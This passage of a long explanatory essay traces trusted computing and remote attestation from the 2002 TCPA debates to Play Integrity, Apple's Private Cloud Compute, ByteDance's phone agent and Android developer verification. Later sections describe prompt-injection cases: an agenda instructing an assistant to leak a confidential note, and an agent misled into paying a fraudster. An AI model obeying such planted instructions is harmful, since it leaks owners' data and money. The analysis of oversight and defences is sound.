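Ross Anderson, a security engineer at Cambridge (not the Anderson of the 1972 Air Force study), published the best-known criticism of trusted computing in June 2002 and revised it the next year. The revised version, *'Trusted Computing' Frequently Asked Questions* (2003), centers on the question "security for whom?" Anderson argued that the technology would give ultimate control of a PC to whoever wrote the software running on it.

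His strongest argument was economic. He cited a theory that a software company's value roughly equals what it would cost all its customers to switch to competitors. A company in a mature market can therefore grow faster than that market only by making switching harder, and sealed storage and attestation would help it do so. In 2003, a law firm could leave Microsoft Office by installing another program, retraining its staff and converting its files. But if a thousand clients had sent it protected documents, it would need each client's permission to move the files. The firm would probably stay, and Microsoft could raise its prices.

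Anderson accepted that owners could switch the chip off, but predicted that "you may have more freedom, but end up having less choice". Programs and services that required the chip would stop working, and he thought this loss might be intolerable by 2008. He also expected censorship, because once programs followed rules from a company's server, a court or a dictator could order the company to make everybody's computer delete a document.

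Stallman focused on power within institutions. In one of his examples, a boss emails an order to shred documents that the auditors need. An employee can normally forward that email to a reporter, but a protected message might not open on the reporter's computer, or might expire before anybody asked about it. Stallman did not deny that trusted computing had good uses, but he wrote that what its supporters say is "often correct, just not important."

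David Safford, an IBM researcher who had a TCPA chip running under both Windows and Linux, thought the critics misunderstood the technology. He complained in *Clarifying Misinformation on TCPA* (2002), a personal reply, that they had confused the chip with Palladium and both with DRM. Anderson's first version said the chip took charge of start-up, which it can't do. The critics also described lists of approved hardware and revoked serial numbers that were not in the specification. Safford added that a serious DRM system would have to resist an owner with tools and patience, and the chip was not designed to do that. He thought DRM was "stupid", but compared blaming the chip for it to banning encryption because terrorists use it.

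Safford was right about the specification, and Anderson's revised version does call the current chip a passive component. But this answers only part of the criticism. Anderson and Stallman were predicting how companies would use a reliable report on other people's computers, and the specification didn't determine that.

The Trusted Computing Group largely conceded this. In its statement of principles, quoted in a commentary by Stanford CIS (2005), the group considered coercing people into using the chip an inappropriate use of the technology, but put preventing such behaviour "outside the scope of TCG". The group held no patents on the technology, so it could not use licence terms to punish members that broke the principles.

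### Seth Schoen's owner override

Seth Schoen, a technologist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, took a position between the two sides. In *Trusted Computing*, Schoen (2003) defended protected memory, secure input and output, and sealed storage as real improvements. He pointed out that the design didn't require anyone to block unapproved programs. He objected to remote attestation because it reports a software change the same way whether a virus or the owner made it.

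In 2003, websites could not reliably detect what software a visitor was using. Some banks required Microsoft's Internet Explorer, and Microsoft's MSN site briefly blocked competing browsers. In both cases, users of other browsers got in by setting them to identify themselves as Internet Explorer. Schoen thought this uncertainty protected owners, because companies could not penalize them for software choices that were undetectable. It also protected competing software. For example, if Windows required attestation, Microsoft could block Samba, a free program that exchanges files with Windows computers.

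The industry replied that attestation was voluntary. Schoen thought this meant little if a bank could refuse to serve anyone who declined. He proposed keeping attestation but letting the owner decide what it reported. *Give TCPA an Owner Override* describes how an owner who is physically at the computer, and who proves ownership with a password or other credential, could tell the chip to sign a report as if its registers held values of the owner's choice. In the paper's toy example, somebody who had installed their own boot loader could have the chip report 20 instead of 64. A virus couldn't do this, because it can't be physically present.

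The table shows what an outsider would learn under each design.

| Who altered the software | Ordinary attestation | With owner override |
|---|---|---|
| A virus, unknown to the owner | There has been a change | There has been a change |
| The owner, deliberately | There has been a change | Whatever the owner chooses to report |
| An employee, on a company's PC | There has been a change | There has been a change, unless the company hides it |
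| A player, to cheat in an online game | There has been a change | Whatever the player chooses to report |

In the third row, the company keeps its oversight because it owns the PC and holds the credential. Schoen admitted that the fourth row describes a real loss. Projects that borrow computing power from volunteers, such as SETI@home, would likewise have no proof that a volunteer's results were genuine.

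An unsigned blog post, *EFF Report on Trusted Computing* (2003), objected that an attestation report the owner can falsify is worthless, and compared the proposal to improving digital certificates by letting anyone forge them. The writer thought it would be more sensible to ask for attestation to be dropped altogether. The post also noted that Schoen was inconsistent in worrying about companies locking customers in while accepting sealed storage, which could also lock them in by encrypting files so that only one program could open them.

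Legal scholar Stefan Bechtold (2003), in *Owner Override*, made a more careful version of the first objection. He argued that override would damage every service that has to allow for dishonest users, including those unrelated to DRM. He suggested regulating how companies used the reports instead. Companies would always receive accurate reports but could refuse a customer only for security reasons, so AOL could not turn away Yahoo's messaging program if it was equally secure. Bechtold acknowledged that a company could easily present a commercial motive as a security concern, and he did not choose between override and regulation.

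The comparison with forged certificates goes too far. With override, an acceptable report means that either the software is acceptable or the owner has deliberately chosen to report that it is. Such a report is useless to a film studio, which distrusts the customer, but still quite useful to a bank that mainly fears thieves' software on an honest customer's PC. The bank's bigger problem would be fraudsters who phone customers and talk them through the override, since requiring the owner to be physically present doesn't stop a caller from persuading them.

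Members of the Trusted Computing Group resisted the idea, and the group never added it to the TPM specification. The companies that wanted reliable reports from other people's computers were better represented in the group than the owners of those computers.

### What became of Palladium

Microsoft had planned to include Palladium in the version of Windows that became Vista. In 2004 it said it was reworking the design, partly because software companies did not want to rewrite their programs for the nexus. Vista came out in January 2007 without the nexus or a protected path to the screen. The main part Microsoft kept was BitLocker, which encrypts the disk and can seal the key to the start-up measurements. It protects the data on a stolen laptop, and the owner keeps a recovery key for when an update or repair changes those measurements.

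Microsoft revived Palladium's central idea in 2015, when Windows 10 used the processor's virtualisation features to run a small secure kernel that the main Windows kernel could not tamper with. The enclave that now protects Recall's screenshots relies on this secure kernel.

Free software developers responded to locked devices by changing their licence. TiVo had sold video recorders that ran Linux and published the source code, as the licence required, but the recorders would not start a modified version. Version 3 of the GNU General Public License, published in June 2007, requires companies that sell consumer devices containing covered software to supply whatever buyers need to install a changed version, including any keys. A company is exempt if nobody, including itself, can replace the software. The exemption matches a principle that Stallman calls installability in *What Does It Mean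 for Your Computer to Be Loyal?*, which holds that users must be able to replace any software that someone else can replace.

The rule has had limited reach because the Linux kernel stayed on version 2 of the licence. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, thought a licence should cover software, not hardware design. The rule also governs only what the device will run, so a bank or a game company can still refuse to deal with a modified device. Version 3 therefore addresses lockdown but does little about attestation.

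Secure boot arrived on ordinary PCs with Windows 8 in 2012. Microsoft's certification rules required makers of Intel-based PCs to let owners turn it off or install their own keys, but forbade turning it off on tablets with ARM processors. Most large Linux distributions start on PCs with secure boot because Microsoft signs a small loader for them. This works well, but a new PC needs a competitor's signature to start Linux unless the owner changes the settings.

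Microsoft officially required a TPM 2.0 chip for Windows 11 in 2021. Many working PCs did not qualify, and Microsoft ended ordinary support for Windows 10 in October 2025. Windows uses the chip mostly to protect disks and login keys, which is what Safford said it was for. But owners could ignore the early TPM, and they now need one to stay on a supported version of Windows. Anderson's warning about the consequences of opting out therefore came partly true, though for a different reason and more than a decade late.

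### Attestation comes to games

Schoen had named cheating in online games as a problem that attestation could solve but override could not. Cheaters try to hide from anti-cheat software by loading altered drivers before it starts, which a record of the start-up can reveal. In 2021 Riot Games began requiring a TPM and secure boot for its shooting game Valorant on Windows 11. In 2025 Activision went further with *Call of Duty: Black Ops 7*, using a Microsoft cloud service to check the PC's signed report remotely.

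Honest players have good reason to want a report that their opponents can't falsify, and they lose little by supplying one themselves. People who run unusual software for reasons unrelated to cheating are worse off, because they must either show what they are running or stay out of the game. Schoen said attestation would impose this choice. Neither game supports Linux, but that is due more to their anti-cheat software, which is built to run deep inside Windows, than to the chip.

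### Which predictions came true

Most of the fears about DRM and documents either came true without the chip or did not come true. In a 2015 postscript to his essay, Stallman called the TPM "a total failure" as a basis for DRM and concluded that the chips then in PCs were not dangerous. Film and music companies had found other methods of DRM. The lock-in that Anderson described for a law firm never happened, although monthly subscriptions and online storage have given software companies other ways to keep customers.

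Stallman had warned in his essay of "1984-style retroactive erasure", and in July 2009 Amazon remotely deleted copies of George Orwell's *1984* from customers' Kindles after learning that the seller had no right to sell the book. Amazon didn't need a TPM to do this because it controlled the Kindle's software and the customers' accounts. The critics were right about what companies would do with control over a device, but they overestimated how much of that control would depend on the TPM.

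In a 2022 postscript, Stallman wrote that the newer TPM could support both attestation and DRM, and that the threat had become "terrifyingly real". His main evidence came from phones, where some banking apps use Google's Play Integrity to reject modified versions of Android.

The supporters' promises had a similarly mixed record. Encrypted disks and better protected keys became common, and employers can check the start-up state of staff laptops before letting them onto the company network. But viruses did not go away. The most attractive promise was a trusted display on which an owner could approve a payment even if Windows had a virus, but such displays never became a normal part of the PC.

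### Whom a report on an agent's computer would serve

An owner away from home might want to check that the laptop their agent works on still runs the system they installed. Their phone could send the laptop a challenge and check the signed report, and in this case an accurate report helps the owner. A mail provider could ask for the same report, extended to cover the agent itself, and admit only agents from companies it approves. An owner who had modified OpenClaw to be more cautious might then be unable to use it to reach their mail. Schoen's override would let that owner falsely report an approved agent to the provider while still getting accurate reports on their own phone, but it would let an owner who had removed the agent's safeguards do the same.

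Such a report would also miss prompt injection, because hidden text in an email doesn't alter any program the computer measures. England and colleagues noticed a similar problem in 2003 with programs that run scripts. Knowing which program is running is little help in predicting what it will do, so they suggested measuring the script too. The same approach for an agent would require measuring everything it reads.

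Attestation alone would let an outsider see which software had started, but not what the agent did with it. The owner could stop the agent at the machine, and an outsider could limit it by refusing service. The maker of the firmware that runs first could falsify the measurements without the owner knowing, and a service could change its list of acceptable measurements overnight without touching the owner's computer.

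## Attestation in use on phones and servers

Attestation is now routine on phones. Google Play Integrity lets the maker of an Android app check the state of the owner's phone, while Apple's Private Cloud Compute (PCC) lets an iPhone check a server before sending it private data. Seth Schoen had objected that attestation exposed owners to companies, but PCC applies it to the company's server instead of the owner's device.

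### How a phone proves itself to an app

Suppose a bank's app wants to know whether it is running on a trustworthy Android phone. The check goes roughly like this:

1. As the phone starts, it verifies the signature on its operating system. Protected hardware keeps the result, and also notes whether the bootloader is locked. (Unlocking the bootloader lets an owner install a different system.)
2. The bank's app asks Google Play services, Google's own software on the phone, for a verdict. The hardware signs a record of the start-up with a key that Google supplied.
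3. Google evaluates the record, and Play services gives the app a token.
4. The app passes the token to the bank's server, which has Google verify it and reads the verdict.
5. The bank decides what to do.

The verdict also covers whether the app is genuine and came from Google Play, according to Google's *Overview of the Play Integrity API*. In the PC version of this exchange, the bank compared the measurements with its own list, but with Play Integrity, Google makes the comparison and the bank receives a label.

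There are three labels for the device. Google's *Improved verdicts in Android 13 and later devices* gives the requirements that have applied since May 2025:

| Verdict | What the phone needs |
|---|---|
| Basic | Working hardware attestation; the bootloader may be unlocked |
| Device | A locked bootloader and a manufacturer's system that Google has certified |
| Strong | The same, plus security updates from the past year |

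Play Integrity previously relied only partly on hardware. Google (2024) announced stricter rules in December 2024 and moved every app to them automatically in May 2025. SafetyNet, an older checking service, had closed permanently in January 2025, according to Consumer Rights Wiki's *Google Play Integrity locks out alternative operating systems* (2026).

Google's main reason was that attackers find hardware evidence harder and more expensive to fake. It also said its servers would collect about 90% fewer signals from each phone for the default verdict, which is better for privacy, and that the slowest checks would take up to 80% less time. These are good reasons. Banks, for example, have to deal with tampered copies of their apps and simulated phones that criminals run in bulk.

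A failed check doesn't block anything by itself. Google stresses that app makers choose how to respond, and suggests milder measures than refusal, such as an extra identity check or a separate game server for less trusted devices. The Trusted Computing Group took a similar position in the 2000s, when it designed the report and left the consequences to others, but Google also decides which phones pass. If a phone fails, its owner can look up its certification in the Play Store's settings, where a button may fix the problem.

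### GrapheneOS's complaint

GrapheneOS is a version of Android built for security and privacy. The forum guide *App compatibility with GrapheneOS* says it passes only the basic check because Google hasn't certified it. When an app requires more than that, owners can rarely do anything except write to its developer.

Google defines a certified device as one that has passed hundreds of compatibility tests, follows Android's security model and shipped with Play Protect, Google's anti-malware software. The last condition is a problem for an operating system that people chose partly to avoid Google's software.

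The device verdict does not require recent updates, so a certified phone that last received a security fix three years ago can pass, while a fully updated phone running GrapheneOS fails. Google expected the update rule for the strong verdict to cut strong responses by about 14.5%, which suggests that many certified phones were out of date.

In a statement reproduced in Tsai (2026), *Attestation News*, the developers of GrapheneOS argue that Google's Play Integrity and Apple's similar system exist to keep people from using hardware and software the two companies haven't approved, and that this is "wrongly presented as being a security feature". That is too strong, since the checks do catch tampered apps and simulated phones. But the developers are right that certification is a poor measure of how secure a phone is and that it favours the company that grants it.

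In its *Attestation compatibility guide*, GrapheneOS asks app makers to use Android's standard attestation function and accept GrapheneOS's official keys. Any developer can use this function without Play Integrity, and it reports which key signed the operating system. A bank could then decide for itself which systems to trust, without calling Google's servers each time. It would have to maintain its own list of trusted systems, which Play Integrity makes unnecessary. It would still depend on Google, whose root key certifies the phone's hardware, but Google would no longer decide which operating systems the bank accepts.

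Public services have a stronger duty than banks to accept unusual phones. The European Union's age-verification project, which lets people prove they are old enough for a website without giving their name, named both companies' attestation systems in its plans. A project maintainer confirmed that keys tied to protected hardware are mandatory, because people could otherwise copy and share credentials. Tsai quotes critics who worry about users of Linux and alternative versions of Android, and about Europe's dependence on two American companies.

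A phone would also fail the device check if its owner modified Android to supervise an agent more closely, for example by logging every file the agent opened. Play Integrity does not let the owner override the result.

### Telling people from agents

In 2023, Google proposed Web Environment Integrity, which would have brought attestation to the web. According to the EFF, it would have forced a computer to disclose its operating environment to websites even if the owner objected. Educated Guesswork's *The endpoint of Web Environment Integrity is a closed Web* records that the EFF opposed the proposal, as did Mozilla and Brave, which make competing browsers. Google dropped it that year.

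Part of the idea returned in April 2026 as a defence against AI agents. Zhen (2026), in *Introducing Google Cloud Fraud Defense, the next evolution of reCAPTCHA*, announced a system that lets websites measure, admit or block agents. When a visitor's behaviour looks suspicious, the site can show a QR code that a person must scan with a phone to prove a human is present. An Android phone needs a recent version of Google Play services to do this, so Android phones without Google's software fail by default, as Android Authority's *Google's next-gen reCAPTCHA system could spell trouble for de-Googled phones* (2026) pointed out in May.

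Critics call this attestation, though Google's announcement does not. Doctorow (2026), in *Google's new remote attestation scheme is every bit as terrible*, objects that the check will let companies block people who use independent versions of Android. Kushnir (2026), in *Google Cloud Fraud Defence is just WEI repackaged*, directly compares the check with the 2023 proposal, though he writes for a company that sells a competing test.

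Some services can now treat an approved phone as evidence that a user is a person, but the evidence is indirect. A successful scan shows that a phone with Google's software was there, and a fraudster can buy phones or pay people to scan codes. Google's stated aim is to make automated fraud "economically unviable", which is more modest than proving that a user is human. Google is also testing a check that asks people to wave at a webcam (McNeal, 2026, *Google wants you to prove you're human with a controversial new reCAPTCHA*). This check doesn't depend on the phone's operating system, but it requires people to send Google video of their hand.

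The QR code has an unexpected benefit for an agent's owner. If an agent shopping on a laptop encounters one, the purchase can't continue until the owner scans it with a phone. Summer Yue had no such checkpoint on a device separate from her agent. But the shop decides when the code appears, and scanning it doesn't mean the owner has approved the purchase. Owners may prove they are human without knowing what the agent has put in the basket.

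Another approach is to identify the agent instead of the person. Under a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth, an agent's operator signs its requests to websites, and Google's system can use these signatures to let sites admit some agents and refuse others. Cloudflare, which protects many websites, has a similar scheme for "signed agents". A blogger quoted by Tsai called it an allowlist for the open web that builders have to apply to join. The signature identifies the operator but carries no information about the device, so it suits an agent run by a large company much better than a copy of OpenClaw modified at home.

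### How a server proves itself to a phone

Apple announced PCC in 2024 for requests too demanding for the model on a phone. Apple can't protect these with end-to-end encryption, as it does iMessage, because the server's model has to read the request. Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* points out that users of ordinary cloud AI have no good way to verify a promise not to keep their data. PCC is meant to supply one:

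1. Apple signs all the software that a PCC server may run. It publishes the measurements of each release in a public log, from which nobody can remove an entry without detection.
2. The iPhone obtains one-time tokens, which prove that it may use the service without revealing whose phone it is.
3. When a request needs a larger model, the phone receives a list of a few available servers. Each server's security hardware has signed a report of the software it is running.
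4. The phone checks the signature and looks for the measurements in the public log. It then encrypts the request so that only servers that passed can read it.
5. The request travels through another company's relay, which hides the phone's internet address from Apple. The server decrypts it, answers and deletes the data.

If a server's measurements are not in the log, the phone sends it nothing.

| | Play Integrity | Private Cloud Compute |
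|---|---|---|
| Machine under examination | The owner's phone | The company's server |
| Who signs | The phone's hardware, then Google | The server's hardware |
| Who checks | Google, then the app's maker | The owner's phone |
| Who approves the software | Google | Apple |
| What the company publishes | The rules for each verdict | Measurements and software images |
| On failure | The app's maker may refuse service | The phone withholds the data |

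PCC serves the owner much better, because a failed check keeps the owner's data on the phone instead of denying the owner access. But a vendor approves the software in both systems. The iPhone uses Apple's code to check the server's software against Apple's list. An owner who wanted to trust only releases examined by an independent auditor would need Apple to add that option.

### What outsiders have found

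The log would be of little use if it held only numbers, so Apple also publishes the software behind each entry within 90 days or once an update replaces it, whichever comes first. A phone may therefore rely on a release for some weeks before outsiders can examine it.

Researchers can run a published release of Apple's Private Cloud Compute software in a simulated server on a Mac, test it with demonstration models, and alter it to see how it behaves. *Security research on Private Cloud Compute* describes these tools, and Apple offers up to $1 million for the most serious flaws. Apple has released the source code for some important parts, but not for all of the software.

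The most thorough outside study so far is by Dittmar, Stephan and colleagues (2026), in *Unlocking Apple's Private Cloud Compute*, who took apart the software on the user's side. They confirmed that Apple's devices follow the PCC protocol and found no sign that answers depended on a user's earlier requests. They also found several differences between Apple's documents and its practice:

- The servers accepted the same "one-time" token between two and five times.
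- Apple's documents describe a check that each token belongs with a longer-lasting credential on the same device. Tokens and credentials from two different Macs worked together anyway.
- The published source code verifies the signature on that credential, but the live service accepted a credential with the signature blanked out.

None of these exposed anyone's messages, and an attacker would still have needed a valid token. But the third shows why published source code isn't enough. Apple's builds are not reproducible, so outsiders can't confirm that the published code produces the program running on the servers. Researchers have to work from the compiled program, which is slower and easier to get wrong.

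Another flaw was a gap in what attestation covers. The official record, MITRE's *CVE-2026-20685* (2026), describes a fault that could have let an attacker in a privileged network position obtain sensitive information. According to SoftwareSeni's *Private Cloud Compute and the Trust Infrastructure Behind Apple's OS 27*, the fault allowed changes to configuration files that the attestation did not measure. A server could have reported the right software while running it with the wrong settings. Outsiders found the fault using Apple's research tools, and Apple fixed it and paid them $150,000. This counts in the design's favour, because a conventional cloud service would have given them nothing to examine.

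### Siri on Google's servers

PCC became more important in June 2026, when Apple rebuilt Siri. The new version runs on a custom model from Google's Gemini family and on Nvidia chips (Stan, 2026, *Apple rebuilds Siri on Google AI and Nvidia chips at WWDC*). It can draw on the user's messages and emails to answer questions (Ahmed, 2026, *How Much Of Your Personal Data Can iOS 27's New Siri Actually See?*).

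Simpler requests stay on the phone or go to Apple's own servers. Apple extended PCC to Google's data centres for the most demanding requests, including those where the model uses tools as an agent does. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* states that Apple devices will still trust only software that Apple has approved, and that Apple will continue to publish that software for inspection. When Apple announced the extension, it was still introducing the full set of protections and planned to finish over the summer.

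Using an agent also complicates attestation checks. According to ConductAtlas's copy of the contents of Apple's security guide, a component called PCC Agent coordinates tools across several servers, and servers can check one another's attestations on the phone's behalf. The phone then relies on the first server to check the others properly.

Dittmar and colleagues found that earlier versions of Apple's software decided whether to use PCC without telling the user, and offered no setting to keep everything on the device. Even summarising an email sent the email to a server. Christoffel (2026), in *Apple adds new popup for AI features that send data to Google*, reports that in July 2026 Apple added a notice for features that send data to Google's servers.

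The move also added hardware from Google, Intel and Nvidia to the trusted computing base. TEE.fail (2025) showed that an attacker with physical access to a machine can defeat its secure hardware. Apple had planned for such attackers from the start. It tries to stop anyone from steering a chosen person's requests to a compromised server, so that an attacker who breaks into one gets only a small, random share of requests. In Google's data centres, it also keeps a permanent record of every machine in the service, and for the most sensitive components it requires attestation rooted in hardware from at least two independent makers. These measures make it much harder to attack a particular person, but the hardware can still be broken.

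### Approved software can still misuse data

Even if the hardware is secure and every measurement is correct, the owner knows only which program is running and still has to find out what it does.

Husain and Nguyen (2026) demonstrated the difference in *The Provenance–Privacy Paradox* with a small imitation of PCC. They wrote two programs that process photographs and put both on the approved list. The programs returned identical processed pictures, but one kept nothing and the other stored about 48 kilobytes of data derived from the picture. The researchers could use that data to reconstruct a 64-by-64-pixel version almost perfectly. Both programs passed every check on all 27 test photographs.

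The experiment didn't involve Apple's servers, and it assumed that whoever ran the approved list would accept a program that kept data. With the real PCC, the phone checks only that a program is on the list, so it couldn't detect one that kept data, but researchers could by studying the published software. Attestation therefore gives owners a reason to trust PCC only if somebody competent examines the releases.

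Chung and Badhe (2026) argue in *Local Is Not a Sufficient Privacy Boundary* that knowing where a computation happens doesn't establish whether it should have used the data. PCC's protections begin after the phone has put a request together. If Siri includes an email about somebody's medical leave in a question about a meeting, PCC will encrypt the email, process it on approved software and delete it, but none of these steps establishes that Siri needed the email.

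Chung and Badhe graded four systems from 0 to 3 in five areas, using public documents and running no tests of their own. Apple's PCC received a 1 for limiting data to what a task needs and a 2 for its rules on retention. They could not determine a grade for how it handles tools and notifies users about where data goes. Microsoft's Recall got the same grades for different reasons, so the grades mean little by themselves, and the paper warns against using them as a ranking. Both researchers work for Google, a supplier and competitor of Apple, but Google's own system did no better.

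The most useful example is a hypothetical assistant that prepares its user for a meeting and can draft a follow-up email. Somebody else wrote the meeting's agenda, which contains an instruction to send a confidential note to an outside address. If the assistant uses Apple's Private Cloud Compute, the phone verifies that the server is running approved software and sends it the agenda. The model reads the instruction and proposes the email. If the phone then sends it, the note is leaked even though every signature was valid.

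Apple's integrity checks cover both the code and the model, but the instruction in the agenda changes neither, so better measurements would not have helped.

Play Integrity has the same limit. A phone can receive the strong verdict while an agent on it, misled by a message, uses the bank's genuine app to pay a fraudster. Google offers app makers an optional signal, app access risk, that can warn the bank when another app can capture the screen or control the phone. That might reveal an agent, but it would not show whether the agent was doing what its owner wanted. Some screen readers for blind people need similar access, so a bank that refused every phone with such an app would also shut out blind customers who use no agent.

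Attestation is more informative about a small program with fixed rules, such as CaMeL's interpreter, which could refuse to send the note to an address taken from the agenda. If a server ran the interpreter, a phone could use attestation to check that the server was running the published version with the published policy. The owner would then have evidence of what the agent could not do, even if the model had been badly misled. Chung and Badhe give their highest grade for tools and routes only to a similar mechanism, a checkpoint that blocks disclosures outside the task, keeps a record, and has been shown to work in tests. Husain and Nguyen recommend limits on what a server may store or send out.

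### Who could see, limit and stop an attested agent

With PCC, the owner could export a report of past requests, including where they went, but could not watch the server while it ran. Apple approved the server's software and decided which tools Siri had. The owner could stop Siri from using PCC by turning Apple Intelligence off, and Apple could stop the service for everyone. Play Integrity let an app's maker limit what the phone, and any agent on it, could do with the app. It did not let the owner observe or stop an agent.

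Google could change which phones pass attestation without changing anything on the phones, and an app's maker could start requiring a higher verdict with just as little notice. Apple could approve a new release for its servers, but the release would have to appear in the public log, so outsiders could notice it even if the phone's owner didn't. An update to the iPhone's software could change how the phone checks that log.

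## Who may put an agent inside an Android phone

Google decides which Android systems pass Play Integrity, but a phone that passes can run many different agents. An agent the owner installs as an app gets limited powers, while one the phone's maker builds in can get far more, because Android reserves its strongest permissions for software signed by the maker or Google. Between December 2025 and November 2026, ByteDance, Google and the European Commission each tried to change who gets those powers or who may put an app on a phone.

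### ByteDance's agent in other companies' apps

On December 1, 2025, ByteDance and the Chinese phone maker ZTE released the Nubia M153, a 3,499-yuan phone with a preview version of an assistant based on ByteDance's chatbot, Doubao. The assistant could operate other companies' apps. Fu (2026), in *突发！豆包想操纵手机，被腾讯和阿里们集体“封杀”*, gives the example of ordering a milk tea, which goes roughly like this:

1. The owner says what they want.
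2. The assistant opens a delivery app and reads the screen, picking out the buttons and text boxes.
3. It simulates a tap, a swipe or some typing, then reads the screen again to see what happened.
4. When the order is ready, it leaves the owner to confirm the payment.

An ordinary Android app can do some of this with the accessibility permission. ByteDance acknowledged using a stronger permission, INJECT_EVENTS, which lets a program insert taps into the system as if a finger had made them. Normally only software with the phone maker's signature can hold this permission. ByteDance said that owners had to authorise the assistant before it could act.

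The method works on almost any app, because the app's developer doesn't have to build anything for it. The developer can do little to block it on the phone itself but can still block it on its servers.

From December 2, some owners who had used the assistant in WeChat, Tencent's messaging and payment app, were logged out with a warning about an abnormal login environment. ByteDance withdrew the WeChat feature the next day. Owners then had trouble logging in to Taobao, Alibaba's shopping app, and some banking apps displayed risk warnings. On December 5, ByteDance restricted the assistant in finance, games and reward schemes, and proposed writing rules with app makers.

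WeChat said it had taken no special action and that the assistant might have set off its existing security controls. This is plausible, since criminals who steal accounts also automate them, and a payment app has good reason to distrust taps that come from software. But Fu also points to a commercial motive. A shopper who asks Doubao for the best-value phone may still buy it from Taobao, but Doubao chooses the phone, so the shopper doesn't browse what Taobao recommends. Tencent and Alibaba were developing their own agents and had little reason to give ByteDance that role.

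### The list of refusals

ByteDance released a consumer version of Doubao Phone Assistant on September 14, 2026. It can search the owner's photos, messages and notes, according to TechNode's *Doubao Phone Assistant launches consumer version with beta phone controls* (2026). *Doubao consumer launch puts system-level AI agents in focus* (Ma, 2026) reports that the ability to operate the phone is now a beta feature. A second phone, the Nubia NaviX Ultra, followed two days later.

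ByteDance also published a Screen Automation Execution Protocol, which lets an app's developer tell ByteDance whether the assistant may operate the app (Hsiao, 2026, *ByteDance's second AI-agent phone drops forced automation for permission*). The developer can give different answers for particular pages and actions. A bank could, for instance, let the assistant check a balance but not make a transfer.

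Most of China's largest app companies refused. Yicai Global's *WeChat, Taobao, Honor of Kings Among 151 Apps to Reject Doubao* (2026) reports that after a 30-day consultation the list of refusals included 65 apps from Tencent and 23 from Alibaba, as well as the payment app Alipay, two large banks and the three biggest telecom operators. Competing AI apps such as DeepSeek and Kimi also refused. Fu put the total at 155 apps at about the same time. ByteDance did not publish the companies' reasons.

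ByteDance has promised to avoid only apps whose developers explicitly refuse, so the assistant may eventually operate the app of a developer who stays silent. The phone's owner also has no say under the protocol. An owner who wants the assistant to send a WeChat message while they drive can't overrule Tencent. Walsh's objection on behalf of the other people in a conversation applies to WeChat too, which is a case for allowing a veto. But refusing access to the whole app also blocks tasks that affect only the owner.

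The protocol relies on ByteDance to honor a developer's refusal, because the assistant still has system-level access afterward. App makers can enforce a refusal through their own servers. On September 24, NaviX Ultra owners reported that Tencent's game Honor of Kings had warned them about their device and logged them out. ByteDance said its assistant had not operated any of Tencent's games, and nobody has confirmed the cause. If the phone alone triggered the warning, people lost access to a game because of an agent they weren't using in it.

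Tencent gives agents access in a different way. In June 2026, WeChat began letting developers of mini-programs, small apps that run inside WeChat, open their services to AI. The first test group included KFC and the ride-hailing company Didi. Tencent is also working with Honor and other phone makers so that a phone's own AI can use some of WeChat's functions. *From Computer-Use Agents to Agent-Use Computers* recommended this kind of separate interface, but Tencent decides which agents can use it.

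ByteDance wrote the protocol itself. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *China's AI companion rules force Doubao, Qwen shutdowns* that ByteDance and Alibaba withdrew user-created companions because of China's rules on humanlike AI, due to take effect on July 15, 2026. Those rules cover bots that imitate people and do not settle what an agent may do inside someone else's app.

### Google checks who made the app

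ByteDance needed a phone maker as a partner, but most agents are ordinary apps, and Android has long let owners install apps from outside Google's store (sideloading). In August 2025, Google announced that apps on certified Android phones would have to come from developers whose identity it had verified.

A developer gives Google their legal name, address and contact details, and may have to show a government ID. They then register each app's package name, which identifies it to Android, and prove that they hold the key used to sign it. When someone tries to install the app, the phone checks that the package name and key belong to a verified developer. If they don't, the ordinary installation fails. Google compared the rule to an airport ID check, which is separate from bag screening.

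Android's developer verification rules took effect on September 30, 2026 in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand. They first applied to apps from participating stores (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). The worldwide expansion starts in January 2027 and will eventually cover every source of apps (Pogorelec, 2026, *Android developer verification will reach every install source*). Phones with uncertified systems such as GrapheneOS are exempt, but they fail Play Integrity's device check.

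Experienced owners can still install unregistered apps through a procedure that Google calls the advanced flow. As Google described it in March 2026, the owner:

1. turns on developer mode in the phone's settings;
2. confirms that nobody is coaching them;
3. restarts the phone and unlocks it again;
4. waits a day, then confirms the choice with a fingerprint, face or PIN;
5. allows unregistered apps for a week or indefinitely.

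Keverenge notes that the friction is deliberate. It targets scammers who stay on a call and talk victims through switching off the phone's protections, a trick that could also have defeated Schoen's owner override. Restarting the phone ends the call, and the wait gives the victim time to ask somebody else. This is better than another warning screen because it can help people who don't read warnings, and it delays experienced owners by only a day.

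### Malware figures and F-Droid's objections

Google supported the plan by saying its analysis had found over 50 times more malware from "internet-sideloaded sources" than among apps on Google Play. Google did not publish the underlying data with this figure, and a ratio doesn't show how likely an owner is to get malware from either source. In earlier announcements, Google had used a similar phrase to describe web browsers, messaging apps and file managers. The figure is therefore reasonable evidence that app files sent by link or message are dangerous, but weak evidence about a carefully run alternative store.

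F-Droid, one such store, distributes open-source apps and compiles many of them itself from public code. In September 2025 it warned that the rule would end the project in its existing form. F-Droid can't force volunteer developers to register with Google, and if it registered their apps under its own name, it would in effect take over the apps' identities. It also pointed out that malware had repeatedly got into Google Play even though Google controls it. Other critics worried about developers who need anonymity, such as those who write apps for protesters in countries where this is dangerous.

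Google announced the advanced flow that November, after these objections, and it partly addresses them. F-Droid's existing users can tolerate a day's delay, but someone who has just heard of the store may give up. The rule also makes F-Droid's survival depend on a procedure that Google can lengthen.

### A harmful agent from a registered company

Developer verification would do little about a harmful agent from a well-known company, because it confirms who made an app, not what the app does. Meta could easily pass, even though its agent Muse could read Signal messages on an Android phone. Verification also wouldn't stop a registered agent from picking up a malicious skill after installation.

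The rule is more useful against criminals who return under a new name each time a store removes them. They would have to find another identity, which costs money and leaves evidence, although people do sell identities. Google could also cancel a developer's registration, and certified phones could then refuse that developer's apps, even those from outside Google's store. This would help contain a dangerous agent, but Google could also use it against a competitor to its assistant, Gemini.

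### Europe orders Google to share Gemini's access

While Google was tightening the rules for apps, the European Commission was telling it to give other companies' AI assistants more access to Android. The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is an EU law on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. Article 6(7) requires a gatekeeper to give other companies free and effective access to the system features that its own services use. In January 2026, the Commission opened proceedings to specify what this means for AI on Android (European Commission, *Commission opens proceedings to assist Google*, 2026). It adopted a binding decision on July 16.

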